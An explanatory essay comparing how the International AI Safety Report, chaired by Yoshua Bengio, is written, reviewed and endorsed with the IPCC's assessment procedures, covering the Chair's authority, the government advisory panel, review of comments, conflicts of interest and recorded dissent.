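# How the International AI Safety Report departs from IPCC assessment procedures, and why

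## What are the two assessments, and why are they compared?

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) reviews scientific research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner. Governments agreed to support the Report in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of member governments that commissions scientists to assess climate research. The Report's founders said that the IPCC had inspired them, but the rules they wrote give governments a much smaller role than the IPCC's rules do.

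The IPCC's reports and the International AI Safety Report are both scientific assessments. An assessment contains no new experiments. It summarizes the existing research on a question for policymakers, including how strong the research is and where researchers disagree, without recommending a policy. Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013), a summary has to be "policy-relevant but policy-neutral". The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, says that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because the companies could not rule out, from tests before release, that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It does not recommend that governments make such safeguards compulsory.

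### The IPCC and its three levels of endorsement

The IPCC's members are countries that belong to the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization. Their delegates meet in plenary to decide whether to produce a report. A scoping meeting drafts an outline, and the delegates then settle the scope, schedule and budget. The IPCC also has an elected Bureau and three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and adaptation to them, and mitigation. Elected co-chairs lead each working group, and its own Bureau picks the authors from lists provided by governments and observer organisations and from other experts known for their publications.

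A full assessment report usually has three volumes, one for each working group. Each volume contains chapters by teams of scientists and a short Summary for Policymakers, whose drafts the co-chairs prepare. A Synthesis Report then brings together the volumes' findings.

Governments endorse these texts at three levels. Approval, the strictest, means delegates discuss a text in detail and agree on it line by line. Adoption means they endorse it section by section. Acceptance means they have not discussed it line by line but hold that it "presents a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject matter".

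Delegates to an IPCC working group approve its Summary for Policymakers but only accept the chapters behind it. The lead authors remain responsible for the chapters' content, and the cover of the volume must describe it as accepted "but not approved in detail". The plenary then accepts the summary and cannot change it, since the working group's session was already open to every government. For the Synthesis Report, the plenary approves a summary of five to ten pages line by line and adopts a longer text of thirty to fifty pages section by section, roughly a page or less at a time. The IPCC allows five to seven working days for this.

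Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, not the full reports, as is often claimed. This difference matters when comparing the IPCC with the Report, because the text that governments negotiate is only a few pages at the front of a long volume.

The IPCC can also publish Technical Papers without approval, adoption or acceptance. These papers go through expert and government review, and the lead authors then finish them in consultation with the Bureau. This route is shorter, but Technical Papers can only use material already in IPCC reports.

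### From the Bletchley summit to the second edition

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister of the United Kingdom, proposed the Report on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he argued that countries had no shared understanding of the risks of AI, and that any such understanding would need updating as the technology rapidly changed. He wanted to "take inspiration from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change" and set up a global expert panel, with members nominated by the countries and organisations at the summit, to publish a "State of AI Science" report.

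In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) announced on 2 November that the participants had agreed and that Bengio would chair the first report. He mentioned the IPCC again, this time noting that governments had set it up to reach an international scientific consensus.

The written mandate of the same day, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), does not mention the IPCC. The Report would summarise the best existing research on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), make no policy or regulatory recommendations, and appear before the next summit. The UK would supply the secretariat. Twenty-nine countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union supported the Report. In Mila's *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK*, a notice from the Quebec AI institute he founded, Bengio described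 the job in similar terms, saying that the first step towards working together was to establish "the scientific lay of the land".

Sunak had spoken of an expert panel that would publish the report. Under the mandate, a group of academics would instead support Bengio in producing it, and the panel, made up of national representatives, would advise. A prime minister's speech is weak evidence about institutional design, and there may never have been a plan for the panel to write the report. Still, the founding document gave the governments' nominees an advisory role before drafting began, so that role was not a response to problems with drafting.

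The Chair and the advisory panel then agreed detailed rules between themselves. Under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*, the Chair takes the panel's advice and has final decision-making authority. In announcing the rules, the UK government called them "inspired by best practice in similar initiatives such as those of the IPCC". This is the strongest of the founders' claims, because it concerns the procedures themselves and not only the general idea. The government named comprehensiveness, objectivity, transparency and scientific assessment as the qualities it had in mind. The IPCC's rules have similar standards, requiring a volume to be comprehensive, objective and balanced, and its review to be objective, open and transparent. These standards cover the text and the conduct of the work, but they don't settle who has to agree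 to the text before it is published, and the two sets of rules differ on that.

The rules provided for two publications in 2024, in the second and fourth quarters. The first, an interim report, was ready in time for the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post from the following months, Bengio wrote that over 70 experts had contributed, including 32 nominees of governments and international organisations and 26 senior advisers. Bengio too named the IPCC as the inspiration, and in the same sentence mentioned bringing together a panel of experts from 30 nations, the EU and the UN.

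The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, a few weeks late but in time for the Paris summit that February. It covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and what techniques exist for reducing them. Mila again cited the IPCC as the inspiration in *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). According to the page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Britain would keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found a suitable long-term home for it.

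The first Key Update, a short publication between editions, appeared in October 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl announced it in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The second followed on 25 November, according to the date on the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026 (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They did so partly to complement the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which the UN General Assembly had created in August 2025. This edition does not list the United States, one of the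 countries at Bletchley, among those that nominated members of the report's advisory panel.

The February 2026 edition is the latest. At the AI summit in India later that month, Bengio said he was "committed to continue supporting such reporting" but gave no date, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The report he presented in July 2026 was the UN Panel's preliminary report, not a third edition of the International AI Safety Report. Mila explained that Bengio also co-chairs the panel, whose 40 experts come from 37 countries.

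### Who "the Chair" stands for

A team of more than 30 people writes the Report. People sometimes speak as if Bengio wrote it himself, because his name is on it and, as Chair, he has the last word. The second edition lists two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Under Bengio's leadership, this team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, and he bears ultimate responsibility for the result.

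The publicity can also overstate the governments' role. The UK government introduced the first edition as "written by 100 AI experts", a count that includes the governments' nominees. Further down the same page, it said more accurately that a group of academics wrote the text with guidance from leading experts. Mila went further and said that governments and international organisations had nominated all 96 of the experts it counted. In fact, the nominees came from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), and they sat on the advisory panel. This matters for the comparison with the IPCC because a text written by a hundred government nominees would be close to an intergovernmental document. The Report is the work of a much smaller independent team, which hears the nominees' comments and decides what to do with them.

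### What the founders borrowed

"Inspired by" is a weak phrase, and none of the founders promised to copy the IPCC's procedures, so a departure from them is not a broken promise. The founders did adopt the IPCC's model of a review of existing research for policymakers, involving experts from many countries and making no recommendations. The treatment of disagreement is also similar. IPCC authors must identify differing views that have significant scientific support, and the UK government described the interim report as highlighting areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent".

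The founders of the International AI Safety Report left out the IPCC's plenary and everything that depends on it. This is a large omission because the plenary makes the IPCC intergovernmental, and consensus among governments is much of what people have in mind when they hold the IPCC up as a model. That is why the comparison is worth making. Like the IPCC's founders, the report's founders wanted an internationally shared understanding of the science, but they tried to get it without asking governments to agree on a text.

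The table lists the main departures, using the IPCC's procedures for one column and the Report's mandate, rules and editions for the other.

| | IPCC | The Report |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | An elected Bureau; elected co-chairs lead each working group | One Chair, whom the UK government commissioned |
| Role of governments | Decide whether to prepare a report and on what; nominate authors; comment on drafts; negotiate summaries | Nominate members of an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback only |
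| Approval | Delegates approve summaries line by line and accept the chapters | No government approves the text; the Chair has the final say |
| Timing | An expert review of at least six weeks, a second review of at least eight with governments, a further government round on the summary, then a plenary session | Interim report in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, two Key Updates in late 2025 |
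| Sources | Peer-reviewed and internationally available literature first; other material under a special procedure | Existing research, with company security analyses and new forecasting work among the evidence |

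## Who writes each report, who checks it, and who has the last word?

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the Report's rules in 33 short clauses. Eleven state aims and principles, such as an open process and a wide range of expert views, and four deal with timing. The other eighteen divide up the work and put the Chair in charge of almost every step.

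### The Chair's powers

Clause 16 gives the Chair "ultimate responsibility" for a report from beginning to end. Clause 17 gives him the final decision on the scope, the membership of the writing group, and the content, "including wording in the final version". Under clauses 18 and 19 he appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers to guide them. He also chairs the advisory panel's meetings and decides what to write if its members cannot agree.

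The rules require the Chair to choose writers from a range of backgrounds, show drafts to the advisory panel, and let its members have their disagreement noted. But nobody can overrule him, and the rules set no term for the Chair and no procedure for choosing or removing one. Bengio, whom the UK chose, has chaired every edition so far.

In January 2025, for example, he used his authority to add a signed "Chair's note" to the front of the first full edition (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). The writers had stopped work on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI had announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio wrote that the results pointed to continued or even faster progress, and that readers should keep this in mind when reading the risk assessments. He also warned that there was no public information yet about how o3 performed in real use. An IPCC author could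 not have added such a note, because once delegates have accepted a volume, its authors may only correct grammar, make minor edits and bring the chapters into line with the summary.

A secretariat supports the Chair. For the interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists a UK government secretariat hosted by the country's AI Safety Institute, plus one person from Mila. By 2026 the secretariat had nine named staff at the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, and five at Mila. It recruits the writers, advises the Chair on whom to pick, collects the advisory panel's comments and coordinates the edits. It decides none of these matters, but it can still affect the text through how it sorts comments and manages edits, and its staff work for one government and for Mila, which the Chair founded. The IPCC has a similar weakness, because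 governments host the technical support units that serve its working groups, according to its page about procedures.

It is also unclear which rules governed the second edition. Clause 15 applies the organisational rules only to the two publications planned for 2024, and clause 14 calls for a review before any further report. The UK government's web page for the rules, *International AI Safety Report* (2024), records only one update since, a new list of panel members in July 2025. Either the review changed nothing or the government did not publish the result there. The process Bengio and colleagues describe in the second edition fits the 2024 rules, so those rules remain the best guide.

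### "Full discretion" and the layers beneath the Chair

Clause 17 seems to clash with the second edition's statement that the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content. Bengio had used almost the same words in 2024 and 2025. The most likely explanation is that the statement concerns outsiders. Bengio and colleagues label it "Independence", and in the forewords to both earlier publications Bengio wrote that it was important to him that the UK government agreed to the writers' complete independence. So governments cannot dictate the text to the team, but the Chair has the final say if he and a chapter lead disagree about a sentence. There seems to be no public record of how often this has happened.

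The disclaimer in the second edition makes the Chair's role look more like an editor's than an author's, because he is responsible for a text that "does not necessarily represent" his views or those of any other contributor or government.

The team's structure has changed since the first edition. In 2024 and 2025, a scientific lead, Sören Mindermann, and a lead writer, Daniel Privitera, worked with a single writing group. For the 2026 edition, the two advised the Chair during planning, from February to July 2025, and then became consultants. Clare, Prunkl and their team, 33 people in all, took over the writing. A separate group of 24 senior advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, reviews the consolidated draft but does not write it.

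### How the IPCC chooses its authors

At the IPCC, delegates decide the scope in plenary, and the Bureau of each working group chooses the authors, who write the chapters. Nobody there holds all the powers in clause 17.

Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, every member country can see the lists of candidates, and the Bureau can add names to them. The Bureau appoints coordinating lead authors, who take charge of major sections, and lead authors, who write them. These authors can enlist contributing authors, who supply text, graphs or data.

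The Bureau must aim for a balance of scientific views, regions and genders, and of people with and without IPCC experience. Each group should include at least one expert from a developing country, and normally two or more. These aims are not quotas, but the Bureau must report to the plenary on how it chose the experts and how far it met the aims.

The Report's rules are much looser. Under them, the process should include experts "across a breadth of views" and, "where relevant", seek a diversity of backgrounds. They do not mention the writers' region or gender, and the Chair does not have to justify his choices to anyone. Of the 33 writers of the second edition, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, appears to work at an institution outside Europe and North America. Affiliations are only a rough guide to where people come from, since many work far from where they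 grew up. The senior advisers are somewhat more spread out, with members at universities in Brazil, Chile and China. The advisory panel, whose members do not write the Report, is far more international.

A supporter of the Report could fairly defend some imbalance by arguing that the best research on the most capable models comes from a few countries, and that a small team has to be chosen for expertise. This argument is weaker for subjects like the labour market or people's reliance on AI, where, as Bengio and colleagues themselves caution, effects may differ between countries.

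The IPCC also has a Chair, but the lead authors are responsible for the chapters. The IPCC Chair leads the writing of the Synthesis Report, but only nominates its writing team, after consulting the working groups' co-chairs, and the Bureau has to agree. As Chair of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio has powers closer to those of a working group's Bureau, co-chairs and lead authors combined, plus the plenary's power over scope.

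### What happens to a reviewer's comment

Both organisations ask many outsiders to check their drafts. At the IPCC, experts review the first draft, and governments receive a copy for information. The authors revise it and send a second draft to both governments and experts for review. Each government returns one combined set of comments. The Report also has two stages of review. Outside specialists read early drafts of the parts they know about, and then the advisory panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups read a consolidated draft.

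Bengio and colleagues thank 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and about 70 individuals who reviewed the second edition informally. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the Report assesses. It makes sense to ask them because they know their own products best and can spot errors that others would miss, but they also have an interest in how the text describes those products.

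The two processes differ more in what happens next. For each chapter, the IPCC normally appoints two to four review editors, usually a member of the working group's Bureau and an independent expert. They cannot have written or reviewed the material they oversee. They make sure the authors properly consider every substantive comment, advise on controversial points, and report in writing to the delegates. If significant scientific differences remain, the editors must ensure that an annex describes them. The lead authors still decide on the text.

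The Report has no review editors. The Chair and his team consider the comments and use them "where appropriate", so they judge criticism of their own work. Most people who write ordinary reports do the same, and it does not mean that the team ignored anyone, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

After a report is final, the IPCC publishes the review drafts, the comments and the authors' replies on its website. A reader can look up what a government or an oil company's scientist asked for, and why the authors agreed or refused. The three editions of the Report name reviewers or advisers but contain no annex of comments or replies, and the UK government's page about the process covers only the rules and the panel's membership. As far as the public record shows, the comments and replies have not been published, so a reader who knows the stages of the process still can't find out what Meta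 or OpenAI said about a draft. This fits poorly with clause 3, under which the process should be "open and publicly known", subject to government confidentiality.

At least five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the second edition (the Alan Turing Institute, the Carnegie Endowment, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and SaferAI) also employ someone who helped write it. They may well have asked other colleagues to review it, but the rules do not require this, whereas the IPCC tells its working groups to seek reviewers who did not prepare the chapter they are reviewing.

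The Report was in one respect more open than the IPCC, because its interim report served as a public draft, whereas the IPCC treats its drafts as confidential until governments have accepted the report. Bengio writes that scientists, companies, civil society groups and policymakers sent extensive feedback in the months after the interim report appeared, and that this feedback strongly shaped the first full edition. The second edition had no full interim version, so this openness may have been specific to the first.

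### Errors and conflicts of interest

The IPCC has also had a formal procedure for errors since 2011. Anyone can report a mistake to its secretariat, which passes the claim to the co-chairs of the relevant working group. If they or their Bureau think it needs action, they consult the chapter's authors. If the authors agree that they made a mistake, they usually write the correction, and the Bureau approves it. If the authors disagree, a small review group examines the passage. If that group finds an error and still cannot agree with the authors, the IPCC Chair appoints at least three experts who had no part in the chapter. If this also fails, the IPCC sometimes publishes a "Contested Erratum", a notice that the dispute remains open.

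The IPCC's error procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, not new research or differences of opinion. The Report's rules contain no procedure for errors. Its writers can fix a mistake in the next edition, and the secretariat gives an address for enquiries, but a person who reports an error has no right to a reply or an independent review.

The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report also differ in how they handle conflicts of interest. The IPCC adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, reviewed its procedures. The policy applies to the IPCC's leaders, the authors responsible for a report's content, the review editors and the staff of the technical support units. According to the IPCC, they must disclose anything that could lead a reasonable person to question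 their objectivity. IPCC leaders, who are themselves subject to the policy, make up most of the committee that oversees it. The committee consists of the elected members of the IPCC's Executive Committee and two people with legal expertise, appointed by the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme.

The public cannot read the declarations either. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares several scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' individual forms in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its forms confidential and has the committee review them. The advantage of the IPCC's system over the Report's is therefore that someone other than the author sees the declaration, even though the public does not.

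Under clause 7 of its own rules, the Report should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The editions print each contributor's employer and occasionally add a detail, such as a note in the interim report that Pascale Fung served as a senior adviser before she took up a post at Meta. They contain no declarations of funding, shareholdings or consulting work. Readers can learn from the affiliations that Bengio works at LawZero, a non-profit developer of safer AI that he founded, but not who funds LawZero or whether a university professor also advises an AI company. This is limited disclosure by the standard of clause 7, and it would be easy to improve.

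### Sources outside the journals

Peer review is slow, and much of the work on the newest AI models appears as preprints, company reports or posts by research groups. Under Clause 9, the Report can use sources that have not been peer reviewed, but it should cite "only high-quality sources".

Bengio gives six indicators of a good source: it makes an original contribution, engages thoroughly with existing research, discusses objections in good faith, describes its methods, states their limits, and has influenced the scientific community. These are not requirements, so the writers have to judge each source on its merits. A paper published last month, for example, may be good even though it has had little time to influence other researchers.

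The IPCC also allows material from outside journals, including reports by governments, industry and research institutions. It gives priority to peer-reviewed work, and authors who use other material take on extra responsibility for checking it. The IPCC does not accept blogs, social networks, broadcast media or personal communications, and it generally does not count newspapers and magazines as valid sources of scientific information.

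These exclusions would be a problem for the Report. Its second edition cites company product announcements, a Reuters story about Meta's spending plans, and blog posts from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A METR post can contain a careful experiment with its methods spelled out, so a rule against blogs would exclude good evidence along with bad. The Report's approach seems better suited to the field, but it relies more on the writers' judgement, and without published comments readers cannot see how reviewers tested that judgement. An asterisk in the reference list appears to mark works from AI companies, which helps readers see where a claim rests on what a developer has written about itself.

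IPCC authors can use material that is not publicly available if they justify it and send a copy to their technical support unit. The co-chairs then have to show it to any reviewer who asks, and the secretariat keeps it after publication. This works for a weather service's unpublished dataset, but it would not work for a company's secret test results, because the company would have to let competitors' scientists see them.

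Companies that review a draft of the Report can correct it or point to published work, but the Report has no procedure for them to submit confidential data. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, count this among its limitations, since much of the most current information about advanced models is proprietary. They propose trusted intermediaries, which would collect data from companies and remove sensitive details before passing it on. The IPCC's rules would not get confidential test results into an assessment either, so the Report's greater flexibility has not helped much on this point.

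### Does one Chair have too much influence?

Bengio holds strong public views on the subject he assesses. In July 2024, between the interim report and the first full edition, he argued in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that uncertainty about extreme risks from AI calls for the precautionary principle, and that "we are still not taking them seriously enough". In an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio*, he spoke as a researcher and not as Chair when he argued that it is in countries' rational interest to reach an international agreement on AI. He seems to take the distinction seriously, but a reader may doubt that anyone can fully keep to it while choosing the writers and approving every sentence.

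The objection applies even if the Chair acts in good faith. A Chair who thinks that extreme risks are neglected may find the researchers who study them more impressive and think that their subject needs more pages. Several writers of the second edition work at organisations that focus on risks from advanced AI, such as Apollo Research, Forethought and SaferAI. That edition's narrower scope also fits Bengio's concerns, though he gave other reasons for it, including wide consultation. The report's focus on risk came from the governments at Bletchley.

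Named critics have mostly criticized the rules or a different body. Pouget and colleagues list the Chair's "full editorial control" as one of several ways the process was not wholly inclusive. They do not accuse Bengio of bias, and they praise the interim report as sober and its writers as diverse. They recommend that in future an international group of independent academics have the last word, rather than one person or governments, with limited input from policymakers. Two of them, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, have also written for the Report, so the criticism comes partly from insiders.

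The criticism of Bengio's own views concerns the UN Panel, which he co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who design them. He attributes this partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which Salvaggio thinks treats AI systems as independent actors. But he infers Bengio's influence from the definition's wording and does not show that Bengio proposed it. He also traces the tendency to leave people out back to the OECD's 2023 definition, where Bengio's influence is much less obvious.

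Tucker and colleagues make the argument more carefully. They note that the UN Panel's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matches the research agendas of some of its most prominent members. They object that the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the membership. They do not doubt those members' integrity. The objection applies even more strongly to the Report, because Bengio is its sole chair, whereas he co-chairs the UN Panel.

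The best reply is that people who disagree with Bengio have taken part and affected the text. Narayanan has been a senior adviser to the interim report and both full editions, and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on *AI Snake Oil*, has been a writer of both full editions. Both are well-known sceptics of claims about AI's power, and Kapoor has criticised a shift from evidence-based safety to "speculation and existential risks". According to Ali, in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, Kapoor led the first full edition's section on open models, which anyone can download and modify.

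Kapoor argued there that one should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people can already do without it. His example was a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed how a language model could help someone make a biological weapon. He said the information was all on Wikipedia too, so the exercise did not show that the model had added any danger. The executive summary of that edition adopts the idea, and Bengio writes in it that a "high-level consensus" had emerged in favour of it. Kapoor, a sceptic, therefore wrote on one of the most disputed subjects in the Report, and his argument reached the part that ministers are most likely to read.

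Bengio, the Chair, also argues for precaution more strongly in his own essay than in the Report. In the first full edition, he and his team leave it to policymakers to choose how much caution to apply to ambiguous risks. In the second, they write that current systems lack the capabilities for a loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. If he had wanted to use the Report for advocacy, he would probably have handled both passages differently.

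This reply is limited because the Chair appoints the sceptics, and a successor could leave them out without breaking any clear rule. Narayanan's name also does not show how much of his advice the team took. And a sceptic can win an argument within a section but have no say over which sections the report includes. The evidence suggests that Bengio has used his powers over the wording fairly, but his influence on the choice of topics is harder to judge.

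Defenders of the process also cite the right to record dissent, which the rules give only to members of the advisory panel. The Irish member used it to object that the tone of the interim report was "excessively negative". A writer like Kapoor or a senior adviser like Narayanan who disagreed with the final wording would have to persuade the Chair, accept the text or withdraw his name.

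## What can a government do to the text?

At the IPCC, a government can act at six points between the first outline and the finished report. At the fifth, its delegates directly negotiate the wording of the summary. For the International AI Safety Report, a government nominates one person to an advisory panel, and its influence then depends on whether that person can persuade the Chair. A nominee who fails to do so can get, at most, a note recording the disagreement.

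### Six chances to intervene at the IPCC

Under the IPCC's procedures, a government can do the following, roughly in this order:

1. It nominates people for the scoping meeting, and its delegates then agree the outline in plenary.
2. It nominates experts as possible authors and review editors.
3. It comments on the second draft of the full report and on the first version of the summary.
4. It comments in writing on the revised summary.
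5. Its delegates approve the summary line by line.
6. Its delegates accept the full report.

An IPCC volume has to conform to the work plan that the plenary approved, so if governments leave a subject out of the outline, one of them can object when it appears in the report. *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), a set of slides by the IPCC's current Chair, quotes a Saudi statement about the 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. The Saudi delegation made its acceptance conditional on stating its "substantial disagreement" with references to national climate pledges. It argued that the plenary had agreed to leave the pledges out when it settled the outline, and it attached a list of sections that it wanted removed. The IPCC still finished the report, and that December the UN climate conference welcomed its completion.

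Under the IPCC's *Principles Governing IPCC Work* (1998), delegates approving a text must use "all best endeavours to reach consensus". This does not quite give each government a veto, because if delegates judge that consensus is impossible, they explain the differing views and, if asked, record them. Scientific disagreements go into the report, while disagreements about policy or procedure go into the record of the session. The Bureau can also add a footnote on a differing view to a Technical Paper, which no plenary approves.

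Skea gives two examples from the 2007 report on mitigation in which a country got its objection printed in a footnote but did not get the passage removed. One passage said that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030, and its footnote reads "Austria could not agree with this statement". In the other footnote, Tuvalu objected to the phrase "low costs", citing a page of the full volume which said that forest projects cost significantly more once one counts what else the land could be used for.

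Delegates can also settle a dispute by explaining a term in a footnote, which Skea presents as an escape route. One footnote defines "unabated" fossil fuels as those produced and used without measures that substantially cut their emissions, such as capturing at least 90% of a power plant's carbon dioxide.

A government that holds out probably has more power than the written rule suggests, because the other delegates want consensus and a holdout can delay it. When Skea spoke in May 2025, delegates had failed at three plenary sessions to agree on a schedule for the next assessment. At the most recent one, they had also failed to agree on the report of the previous session. According to an IPCC statement, they agreed on a workplan for 2026 in October 2025.

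IPCC authors limit the changes governments can make. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal for a large AI research conference to learn from the IPCC, describes scientists as able to veto any edit that does not reflect the scientific consensus. The IPCC's written procedures give authors less power than that. Approval means that the summary is consistent with the facts in the full volume, and the coordinating lead authors should have a say on whether it is. An author who can show that a proposed sentence contradicts the chapter therefore has a strong case against it. The case is weaker when a government wants to soften a finding or leave it out, because a shorter or vaguer summary can still be consistent with the chapter.

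### One seat on an advisory panel

Under the UK government's 2024 rules for the Report, the advisory panel meets at least twice during each report's development, comments on drafts, and advises on the scope and the choice of writers. In the interim report, Bengio thanked the panel's members for "initially shaping the report's scope" and for later commenting on the full draft, so at least some of their advice came before the team had written much.

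After publication, the members also "share and promote the findings of the report" in their home countries, according to the UK government's list of members from July 2025. This could be awkward for a member who disagreed with the findings.

Under the rules for disputes, the Chair and the secretariat first try to bring the panel's members to a consensus. If the members still disagree after their meetings, the Chair makes the final decision. The members then see a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

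This last step is much like the IPCC's footnotes, but it gives an objecting country less leverage. IPCC delegates have a reason to offer that country something, since they cannot reach consensus without it. The Chair of the Report can print the note and publish, and no rule requires him to give way. He still has some reason to avoid doing this, because a report with objections from ten countries at the back would be less convincing as a shared understanding of the science.

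### The Irish notes

One panellist is known to have used this right. The interim report, published in May 2024, included a page headed "Differing views" with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a public research funder. The first was about the report's tone. Seoighe accepted that the writers had said the future of AI was not predetermined, but he thought their language could suggest that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that this might reduce the report's influence on policymakers.

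In his second note, which people mention less often, Seoighe asked for future reports to assess the effects of generative AI on education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to include regulatory as well as technical ways of reducing these risks. He also wanted them to discuss human rights assessments carried out before companies deploy AI systems, and called their absence "a significant omission".

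It is hard to tell whether the notes changed anything. The introductory pages of the first full edition contain a new statement that AI helps people and organisations "most of the time, in most applications". This would partly meet the first complaint, but the Report does not link the statement to Seoighe, and many other people had commented on the interim report by then. On human rights, the Report later moved away from what he wanted, because the second edition narrowed its scope and left the subject to other assessments.

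Neither full edition lists a "Differing views" section in its table of contents. Some nominees may still have disagreed with the text, since the rules also allow a dissent to go in a footnote. A nominee may also have objected during drafting and then decided not to do so in public. The first full edition says that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but doesn't name anyone.

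The option seems unlikely to have lapsed by 2026, though it is unclear whether the 2024 rules still applied. When officials updated the UK government's page about the panel in July 2025, during the planning of the second edition, it still described the right to have dissent noted.

### Officials or independent experts?

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the advisory panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach. This statement had already appeared in the first and second Key Updates, which the UK government published in October and November 2025. The list of contributors in the first full edition has no such statement and describes the panel only as nominated by governments and international organisations.

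The panel's earlier work included advice on scope and an objection to the tone of a report, both of which involve more than technical judgement. In 2025 and 2026, panellists may have commented only on whether the text was accurate, leaving aside whether their governments liked it.

The Report's disclaimer also distances every participating government from the writers' conclusions in advance, so a government's nominee can sit on the panel without the government appearing to endorse them. At the IPCC, a government that wants similar distance has to ask for it. Skea's slides show that when delegates approved the 2018 summary on 1.5°C of warming, the United States put on record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings.

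The membership list includes both officials and independent experts, so it doesn't show in which capacity the nominees act. More than a dozen of the 31 people on the July 2025 list worked for a ministry or public agency. The American nominee was a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and the Turkish nominee was the industry ministry's director general for European Union and foreign relations. China, India and Spain nominated researchers. Japan's nominee, Hiroaki Kitano, was the chief technology officer of Sony Group.

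The rules call the members "nominated representatives", which suggests that they speak for their countries. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) likewise calls Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, "Australia's representative". But the rules neither require members to follow instructions from their governments nor forbid them to. An official is likely to ask colleagues what the government thinks of a draft, while a professor may send in only a professional opinion.

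The IPCC separates these roles more clearly. Delegates speak for their governments in plenary, and authors write as experts, even when a government nominated them. For the Report, one person may have to do both jobs. This ambiguity does little harm while the panel only advises, but it would matter a great deal if the panel gained a vote on the text.

### A sentence about job losses

A hypothetical example shows how much these powers matter. Suppose a draft summary contains the sentence "General-purpose AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for clerical jobs." Such a sentence could easily appear, since all three editions of the Report have a section on the labour market. Suppose also that the evidence for it is credible but disputed, and that one large country, home to several AI companies, wants the sentence removed.

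If the assessment followed the IPCC's rules, the country could try to influence the sentence before anyone had written it. While delegates were agreeing the outline, it could ask them to drop employment, or to call the topic "changes in work", which would invite material on new jobs as well as lost ones. It could nominate as authors economists who doubt the finding, though the working group's Bureau might not choose them. It could then comment on the second draft, citing studies that found no effect on hiring. The authors would have to consider the comment, and anyone could later read their reply.

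If the sentence survived all this, the country's delegate could object to it at the approval session. Deleting it would require the other delegates to agree, and a country with many unemployed young clerks might insist on keeping it. The delegates would probably compromise. They might change "has probably reduced" to "may have reduced, in some countries", or add a sentence about the jobs that AI creates or a footnote defining clerical work. The authors could block a claim that AI had increased hiring if their chapter said otherwise, but they would find it harder to resist these smaller changes, because all of them fit a chapter that describes disputed evidence.

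If nobody gave way, the large country could get a footnote like Austria's. When its delegates accepted the full volume, they could also state for the record that they did not endorse the findings. The chapter on employment would be much harder to change than the summary. Delegates could still ask for changes, and if they had reworded the summary, the authors might have to adjust the chapter to match it.

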